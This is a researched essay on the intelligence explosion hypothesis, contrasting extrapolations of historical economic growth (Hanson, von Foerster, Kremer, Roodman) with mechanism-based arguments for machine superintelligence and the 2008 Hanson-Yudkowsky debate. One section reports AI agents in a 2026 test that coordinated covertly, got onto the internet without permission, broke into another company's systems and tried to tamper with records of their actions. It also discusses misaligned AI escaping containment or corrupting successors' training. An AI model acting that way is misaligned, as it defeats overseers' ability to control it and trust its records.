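# The Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis and Machine Superintelligence as a Route to Rapid Growth

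## What is an intelligence explosion, and why does its speed matter?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI helping to build better AI. The name and the best-known argument for it come from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good supposed that a machine far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

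Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but later writers questioned this. A machine that can design a better successor may still not set off an explosion, because the successor may be only slightly better, take years to build, or find the next improvement harder than the last. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gave the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. A programmer can run it on its own code, but the first pass might yield a gain of 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains shrink to nothing.

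Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI over repeated generations, can therefore slow to a stop as well as accelerate. (Yampolskiy uses the term more strictly, for a system that "gets better at getting better".) Good's three steps give a reason to expect a feedback loop but don't establish how strong it would be.

### The history of the idea

Good was chief statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, and Turing made part of the argument before him. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, dates Good's first version to 1959. In *Speculations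 on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, Good (1959) described an "explosion" that would occur once a machine designed a better machine. Good thought it would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

By 1965 Good was more hopeful. He opened his paper that year with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that the machine is the last invention humanity need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote the argument often omit. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat later found a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good took back his optimism. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good had come to suspect "extinction" should replace "survival"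 in the paper's opening sentence, because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

Few of Good's colleagues took up the argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that although Good was an eminent academic, the discussion took place mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in the popular press. One exception was Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a series of milestones, from a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, through one with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science, to one with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. Solomonoff also gave a simple model of the last stage, in which growth goes to infinity at a finite date.

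The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its most famous label, "the Singularity", meaning a point past which existing models of the world stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but as Vinge noted, von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technological progress getting faster and faster. Vinge's Singularity required a mind greater than a human one, which could come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology.

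By the end of the century, "singularity" could mean accelerating technology in general, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, or Good's feedback loop. A person can believe any one of these and reject the rest. Largely for this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the term. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he complains that writers had used it in many different senses and that it had picked up a techno-utopian, almost religious air. He wrote instead of an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence, and said that the case for taking them seriously need not rest on fitting curves to past economic growth.

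Early forecasters did badly on dates. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Bostrom's reply to this sort of record is fair but limited. Past overprediction shows that the technical problems were harder than the pioneers supposed, but it does not show that nobody will solve them. The idea has also spread well beyond internet forums. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with a group that included senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems. The paper defines an explosion as a speed-up in which AI, by contributing to its own development, compresses several years of advances into a few months or less.

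### Four things that are easy to confuse

Writers often discuss human-level AI, superintelligence, an intelligence explosion and rapid economic growth together, and sometimes treat them as one event. An argument for one is then easily mistaken for an argument for all four.

Start with human-level AI. The expert surveys that Bostrom discusses define it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is a much higher bar: a system that far exceeds the *best* human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. In a short essay that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, treats the two as separate steps with separate timetables. Human-level AI might take decades or centuries, Bostrom wrote, but the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker. The experts in the later surveys were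 more cautious. Their median answers put a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 75% within thirty. (The samples were small, and Bostrom, who leaned towards a faster transition, warns against reading much into them.)

In 1965, Good gave a reason to expect the second step to be shorter, in reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. The factor of two is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is stronger. Human ability is where evolution happened to leave us, and there is no particular reason for engineering progress to stop there.

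"Human-level" is also an imprecise term, because a machine's abilities may improve at different rates. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

The term "intelligence explosion" refers to the pace of AI progress rather than the level of capability reached. AI could reach superintelligence through forty years of steady progress, without an explosion. AI research could also speed up tenfold for a year and then stall for lack of new ideas, leaving systems much better than before but still short of superintelligence.

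Economic growth measures the output of goods and services, so an explosion could in principle take place inside a handful of data centres while the economy outside grew much as before. Chan and colleagues, who take the explosion very seriously, allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time to run, specialised materials need new supply chains, and regulators have to give approval.

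### How developers train and run an AI model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights until its output improves, rather than writing the rules it follows. Bostrom gives the example of a network that learned from sonar recordings to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts, although nobody had worked out beforehand how to define the categories or which features of the sound to look for.

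Training a language model follows the same principle on an enormous scale. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over a large part of the internet. Developers then train the model further in rounds known as post-training. In some rounds, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a computer checks the answers, and the algorithm uses the successful attempts to adjust the weights again. A large training run can take three months or more.

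Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the weights usually stay fixed and the model produces its answer one token at a time. Training is expensive but happens once per model, whereas copying the result costs next to nothing. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that teaching the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal and teaching the next one very little, since its owner could transfer the contents of memory. A company can therefore run many copies of one model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity alone at around ten trillion tokens a day.

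All of this uses compute, the computing hardware and processing available to a developer. Developers divide it among training, inference and experiments. Experiments need compute because developers usually test a new training method by training a model with it. Adding compute requires more chips, which in turn require factories, power supplies and buildings that take years to complete.

Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and methods on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level about every four and a half months. At that rate, a training run that occupies 1,000 chips today would need about 160 a year from now. The developer could use the spare chips for a stronger model, more copies of the existing one or more experiments.

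That figure measures efficiency, or getting the same performance with less compute. Software progress also includes new capabilities, which no earlier system could have matched with any amount of compute available at the time. Chan and colleagues admit it is unclear how to combine the two in a single measure.

Software improvements can feed back into AI research faster than hardware improvements. If AI helps design a better chip, someone still has to manufacture and install it before it can contribute to further research, whereas if AI finds a better training method or a cheaper way to run a model, the company can use it in its own research almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software-driven explosion, which could happen without new hardware.

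### Why speed matters

Solomonoff gave an early description of what a sudden acceleration would be like for the people living through it. He imagined a scientific community a hundred times the size of the present one. Relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, space rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers arrived over about a century, but in his scenario they would all arrive in a single year, though any one of them might take a person years to understand. He added that governments had had decades to think about nuclear energy and had still used it poorly.

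Chan and colleagues give three reasons to think this speed is dangerous. One is that society would have less time to adapt. Whether it comes slowly or fast, advanced AI may help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and it may disrupt the labour market. An explosion would bring these problems sooner and leave less time to address them, including less time for countries to agree not to develop a particular technology.

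AI could speed up attack and defence equally in computer security, where both are largely digital, but probably not in biology. AI could help to design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject the vaccine. The more a defence depends on physical work and human organisation, the further it falls behind when AI speeds up the digital part.

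Human oversight would also weaken. As people hand over more of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems might fill the gap by supervising other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable. The fear is that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it.

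Chan and colleagues point to an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that containment can fail, but it isn't evidence about an intelligence explosion, because it happened without one. Investigators had weeks afterwards to work out what the agents had done, whereas in an explosion the developer might have trained the agents' successors by then.

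The remaining danger is concentration of power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. Faster AI progress makes a small lead large. If progress ran at ten times its present pace, a developer three months ahead of its competitors would hold an advantage worth two and a half years of progress today. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals, anticipating this, might strike first. Inside a country, officials or executives with secret access to the best systems could use them against the institutions meant to check them. Automating government work would make this easier, because seizing power normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants.

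Chan and colleagues present these only as arguments about what could happen, and they also list factors that would reduce the harm. If AI becomes superhuman in a few fields first, society gets some warning. AI could speed up safety research as well as capability research. If competitors catch up quickly, no one actor's lead lasts long enough to matter.

An explosion could also bring forward medical cures by years or decades, along with technologies such as manufacturing that builds things atom by atom. That speed could save people who would otherwise die waiting for a treatment. Chan and colleagues include the harm of delayed progress among the things governments should weigh before they restrain automated research.

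## What do the curves of past economic growth predict?

The oldest numerical forecasts of a sudden acceleration in growth are based on economic history and don't involve computers. Economists have estimated population and output in past centuries. If growth has sped up before, extending a curve fitted to those estimates might show when it will speed up again.

Economic growth has sped up. Bostrom measures the change by how long the economy took to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago that took about a million years. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, it took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Researchers disagree about whether this happened in a few jumps between long periods of steady growth or in one continuous acceleration, called hyperbolic growth. Either pattern, extended into this century, gives growth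 far faster than anything on record.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson is the main proponent of the first view. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who derived them from past population. The curve combines three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. The doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming, and 6.3 years for industry.

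Farming cut the economy's doubling time from 224,000 years to 909, speeding growth up by a factor of about 246. Industry cut it to 6.3 years, a further factor of about 144. Hanson then asked what would follow if a third jump were about as large. The doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to about sixteen days with a factor of 144, or nine days with a factor of 246. Even at the slower rate, the economy would be several million times larger after a year.

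When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, not every 6.3. On his curve, the present is a slow blend of farming and industry, and industry becomes the larger part only in 2020. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson started from the actual fifteen-year figure and put the two past jumps in growth at 250-fold and 60-fold. He concluded that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", although dividing fifteen years by those factors gives 22 to 91 days.

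The well-known two-week doubling time also depends on which curve one picks. Hanson fitted a second curve, a simple sum of four modes, which matched the data almost equally well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-mode curve). It splits modern growth into a mode that doubles every 58 years and another that doubles every 15. If the next jump resembles one of the earlier ones on this curve, the new doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

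Hanson prefers the three-mode curve. But when he refitted both curves to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century, the four-mode curve was much more accurate. World output grew 37-fold over the century. The four-mode curve predicted 35-fold growth and the three-mode curve 22-fold.

Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are even less reliable. One way to estimate them is to assume that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. To get a date in the future, Hanson either counted the doublings differently, which gave 2067 and 2075, or used the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, which gave 2072.

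A more basic problem is that history contains only two jumps. Hanson accepts in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the causes of changes in the growth rate "can be counted on the fingers of one hand". Brain size adds a third case, but it isn't a measure of output. Two jumps show that jumps can happen, but they are very weak evidence of how big a typical one is or whether there will be another. Hanson responds in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, and also foolish to ignore the few we have. That seems right, but it is a much better reason for keeping an open mind about a third jump than for accepting a forecast of nine to sixteen days.

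### How hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. A single equation covers both:

rate of increase = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

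Suppose that B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 200 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times within that period. Mathematicians call the end of the period a finite-time singularity. Any value of B above zero produces one, though a smaller B delays it. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the singularity is best read as the date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world.

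### The doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation of this kind for world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as individuals compete for food. The three argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale and so improve its own living conditions. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

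population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The expression in brackets is the number of years left until 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. On that date, the equation divides by zero and the predicted population is infinite.

The exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe that humanity would breed its way to infinity, and used the equation to draw attention to population growth. (The paper ends with a call to bring birth rates under deliberate control.)

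At the start of 1960, doomsday was 66.87 years away. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The real population was slightly higher, at about 3.0 billion. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still higher than the equation's figure in 1994, halfway to the date. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence from the equation to around 2000, and the gap then grew quickly. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the equation gives about 27 billion people, but the real population was about 7.8 billion. At the start of 2026, the year of the predicted doomsday, it was a little over 8 billion.

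The equation failed because people began to have fewer children. The average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The earlier data showed no sign of this decline. The equation had matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of 7%, and according to the original paper, its forecasts would have grown more accurate over time. It would have predicted the same doomsday to within 300 years using population figures from Charlemagne's time, 110 years using those from Elizabeth I's and 30 years using those from Napoleon's. Yet it stopped matching the actual population within about four decades of publication.

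### Kremer's explanation

A curve that fits is more convincing if there is a reason for its shape. The economist Michael Kremer gave one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two old ideas. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) explains both in plain terms.

The first idea is that a larger population invents more. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can benefit from all of them, because using a method of baking, unlike eating a loaf, leaves it available to others. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

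The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus. When farmers find a way to grow more food, more of their children survive, and the population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Technology therefore determines how many people can live, and population grows in step with it. Together, the two ideas imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1, and von Foerster and his colleagues had found almost exactly that value by fitting a curve.

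In a paper posted by Equitable Growth, DeLong lists the population figures that Kremer used. There were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500, 720 million in 1750, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. These figures imply that average population growth rose from 0.04% a year before the year 1 to 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1750, and then to 0.7% a year between 1850 and 1950, roughly as the theory requires.

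A worldwide trend cannot show that population caused the acceleration, because so much else changed at the same time. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the theory than the worldwide curve, because it compares different places over the same period.

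Kremer's theory also helps to explain why the doomsday equation stopped working. In the theory, growth accelerates because each gain in output produces more people, who then have more ideas. From about the 1960s, higher incomes went with smaller families, and this feedback stopped. It would resume if societies could turn output into new researchers in some other way, for example by building machines that do research.

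### Roodman's estimate

The economist David Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives the mathematics, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* is his version for general readers, published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. He modelled the world's economic output rather than its population, so the fall in birth rates is less of a problem for the model.

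Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated deviations from it as errors. Roodman instead modeled growth itself as partly random. In his model, the growth rate at each moment has one part that rises with the size of the economy, a constant part for wear and decay, and a random shock. Shocks can have lasting effects. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would shift every later event. From each known output figure, the model calculates how likely each possible value of the next one is. Roodman chose the parameter values that make the actual series as a whole most likely, then used the model to project where the economy might go from 2019.

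His preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BC onwards and gives a B of 0.55. In this fit, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman does not offer this as a forecast, and says the outcome "seems crazy". He calls it an outside view, an estimate from the general record that ignores the details of the present case. On an inside view, which starts from those details, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will grow more slowly as they catch up with rich ones. He thinks each view exposes weaknesses in the other.

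Roodman also has a theoretical argument that does not depend on ancient data. Standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, as seems reasonable over thousands of years, growth almost always speeds up or dies away, so steady growth is what needs explaining. But when he added a natural resource that production uses up, the economy in his model began to explode and then output crashed to zero.

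The date of 2047 is less certain than its standard error suggests. Different choices about which data to include move it to 2041 or 2060, and the same method applied to population alone gives 2175. The date also moves later as new data are added. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019. DeLong's output figures through 2000 give 2022, which has already passed.

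### Can anyone know how fast the ancient economy grew?

All these curves depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman estimated total output in 10,000 BC by multiplying a guess at the population by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. The many published population estimates agree fairly well, but largely because historians copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls his own data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

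Roodman tested how much this matters by scaling all the old figures down and then up, changing the oldest most. The median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring if the guesses tend to be too high or too low overall, but less so if the errors differ from one date to the next, because such errors could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off change from a farming economy to an industrial one fits at least as well. When he estimated B from population figures up to 1700, the plausible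 range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's range for B includes zero, so the population data before 1700 don't settle whether B is above zero either.

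The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the accelerating curve by extrapolating backwards from population estimates. On the usual figures, population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous ten thousand years as well, it would have multiplied by about 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point during the farming era. But Christiano acknowledged that the argument is very sensitive to the population estimate for the year 1, which could easily be wrong by enough to remove the evidence. If population actually only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite believable.

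That left them disagreeing about which explanation is more likely before one looks at the data. Christiano favours continuous acceleration because it is simpler. The separate-modes curve has more parameters, so it should fit better whether or not it is true. This somewhat weakens a comparison Hanson made, in which the best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10%, because his own curve has eight parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Christiano also thinks that growth since 1500, where the data are best, looks like a gradual acceleration.

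Garfinkel replied that it is natural to treat farming and industrial societies separately because they differ in so many ways, from their sources of energy to the existence of organised research. He also thinks the period after 1500 was unusual, because potatoes and maize from the Americas let the population of the Old World surge. He argues only that the figures are too poor to show whether growth was hyperbolic, and on that point he has the stronger case. Even *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating pattern, calls the past data an ambiguous fit.

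### The slowdown since about 1960

Both curves also imply faster recent growth than the data show, and the data for this period are good. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. On Hanson's curve, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so growth that year is the average of the two modes' growth rates, about 5.5%. On Roodman's, leaving aside shocks and decay, an economy with a B of 0.55 that is 28 years from infinite output must already be growing by about 6.5% a year.

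Roodman checked where each actual figure fell within the range his model predicted for it. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 get steadily closer to the top of the range, and those from 1960 onwards get steadily closer to the bottom. A single great transition that is now mostly over would produce this pattern, but random variation around a hyperbolic trend would not.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* agrees that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, but still argues that the longer record supports the possibility of a radical increase. A comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* instead takes the slowdown as a sign that growth has already peaked. World growth fell from about 6% in 1965 to about 3.5%, whereas earlier in history four doublings of output had always brought a clear rise in the growth rate.

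Roodman answers in Coefficient Giving that growth has slowed before, and that each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He accepts that this time may be different but says we can't be sure. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the current slowdown rules out a new acceleration. But it doesn't help predict when growth would accelerate, because a slowdown that can last sixty years can presumably last a hundred.

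Christiano thinks growth will probably accelerate again one day, but he sums up the historical evidence on whether it will happen soon as "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this an important change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Mainly, it leads him to look at what is happening in technology.

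## How does the case for machine superintelligence differ from extending those curves?

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with Hanson's growth modes but says he doesn't place much weight on them. The case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously, he writes, "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". Bostrom thinks there are stronger reasons, which start from the machines themselves and don't depend on estimates of past economic output. He does see how someone could get from the curves to superintelligence. If another jump in growth made the world economy double in a matter of weeks, it would be hard to explain without minds much faster and more efficient than ours. But someone who reasons this way has to accept the growth forecast first.

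### The two arguments side by side

The curve-fitting argument runs roughly as follows:

1. World output has grown faster and faster over history, whether in jumps or continuously.
2. Whatever caused this is still at work.
3. So growth will speed up again, at about the date and rate that the fitted curve gives.

The mechanism argument has different premises and a different conclusion:

1. People will build machines that do AI research at least as well as the best human researchers.
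2. Those machines will build better machines, which will be better at research.
3. Each improvement will help the next one along by more than enough to make up for the rising difficulty of finding it.
4. So AI progress will accelerate and carry machines far past human ability.

If the curve-fitting argument is right, a few numbers describe thousands of years of growth, and a new acceleration would not be strange. But the curve doesn't identify a cause, and it would fit equally well if the next acceleration came from AI, a new source of energy or something nobody has thought of. The mechanism argument identifies a cause and explains why the acceleration would begin in AI research rather than in, say, farming. However, its premises don't establish when anyone will build the first machine that could start it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the timing of an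 explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't.

Different evidence counts against each argument. The poor quality of the ancient figures and the slowdown since about 1960 weaken the curve-fitting argument but not the mechanism argument. If a company fully automated its AI research and progress continued at the old pace, that would badly weaken the mechanism argument, though the world economy might still speed up for some other reason. Nobody can run this test until the machines exist, so for now the evidence is indirect and mostly concerns how quickly ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

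### Explosion without growth, and growth without explosion

The two conclusions are also about different things. Yudkowsky warns that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general economic or technological speed-up. He gives the example of a model by Hanson in which companies scan human brains and run the scans as software, so buying a computer in effect means buying a skilled worker. The economy's doubling time falls to months, but no mind in the model is smarter than the smartest living person, and none designs a smarter one.

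The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws the same line from the other side. He thinks the case for an explosion is weak, but he sets it apart from a group of "weaker economic claims" that he considers contentious and still worth taking seriously. So a person can reject the explosion and expect fast growth, or the reverse:

| | The economy grows rapidly | The economy does not grow rapidly |
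|---|---|---|
| **AI progress explodes** | AI designs new technology, and factories and firms put it to use quickly. | AI becomes superhuman inside a few data centres, while slow experiments, construction and regulation hold back the world outside. |
| **AI progress does not explode** | Machine workers of roughly human ability become cheap and numerous, as in Hanson's model. | AI improves steadily or stalls, and growth stays near its present rate. |

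Curves of past output can help to choose between the columns. They don't help with the rows, which depend on how AI research works.

An argument based on machine intelligence instead of economic curves can still extend a trend too far. Thorstad uses the failed forecast of an infinite population in 2026 as a warning that growth in machine intelligence could slow down too. Someone who predicts an explosion therefore needs a reason to think rapid growth will continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude.

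### The debate of 2008

Hanson argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Both agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-run trends were only suggestive. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

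Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that seeks investment after finding a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret, round after round, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could use a head start to pull far ahead of everyone else, it looked like this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community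 of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools made his engineers only slightly faster, because most of the work took place in their brains, which the tools didn't change. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of nearly all history. Evolution produced better animals but hardly got better at evolving, with sexceptions such as sexual reproduction being rare, and people have built up science and technology with the same brains that invented farming. An AI that could redesign itself would be the first case in which every part of the system making the improvements could itself be improved.

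To show how much difference this makes, Yudkowsky imagined chip designers who are themselves software running on the latest chips. Suppose that chips double in speed every eighteen months with human designers, and that the software designers move to new chips after each doubling. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to three years. Yudkowsky said plainly that this wasn't a forecast. But the growth he described has the same form as the hyperbolic curves, and he derived it without using any data on past output.

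Hanson was not persuaded by the mathematics. He replied that economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that these usually add up to ordinary exponential growth. Anyone can get a curve that goes to infinity by picking two things that help each other and leaving out diminishing returns and everything else. A real explosion requires a loop much stronger than all the effects that work against it. This was Hanson's best reply, and Yudkowsky had no measurements to answer it with.

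### How to reason about something new

Much of the debate concerned what counts as good evidence. Hanson relied on concepts from the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He said new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. He tested Yudkowsky's theory by arguing that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson's figures put all three jumps at a similar size. Yudkowsky replied that output and population are poor measures of how quickly designs improve, since a better kind of wolf may replace the old kind and leave no more wolves than before. Hanson answered that a theory with no connection to the historical record should have some other data to support it.

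Yudkowsky argued against Hanson that past patterns hold only while their causes stay the same. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling could depend on calendar time, on growing investment, or on how much thinking human engineers have done. All three explanations fit the past, but they predict different rates of progress once the engineers are machines that think a million times faster, and more data from the era of human engineers can't show which is right. He argued that in such cases one has to look at the causes and accept rough conclusions, such as that progress would speed up.

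He also objected that grouping farming, industry and self-improving AI together as "transitions" assumes most of what Hanson wanted to prove. But Hanson was not sure the series of growth modes would continue. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it didn't, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

Neither method is safe, because Hanson's can miss a real change in causes and Yudkowsky's offers few chances to discover that the theory is wrong.

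### Would one project pull ahead?

Yudkowsky expected that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the gains would stay inside one system, largely because differently built AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two programs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, in effect in different languages. In 2008, almost nobody who wrote an AI program loaded it with knowledge that another AI had already worked out. An AI could therefore change itself far more easily than it could sell the change to others. Yudkowsky also imagined a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas hominid brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

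Hanson thought this wrongly generalized from the habits of academic researchers, who share little because they get credit for new designs. Commercial developers settle on common standards because sharing is profitable. He divided an AI into its architecture, or basic design, and its content, the many smaller pieces that make it useful. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, and developers buy and sell that content, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a rapid series of deep insights into architecture, and Hanson saw no sign of such a series in the history of AI. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he thought was far too little.

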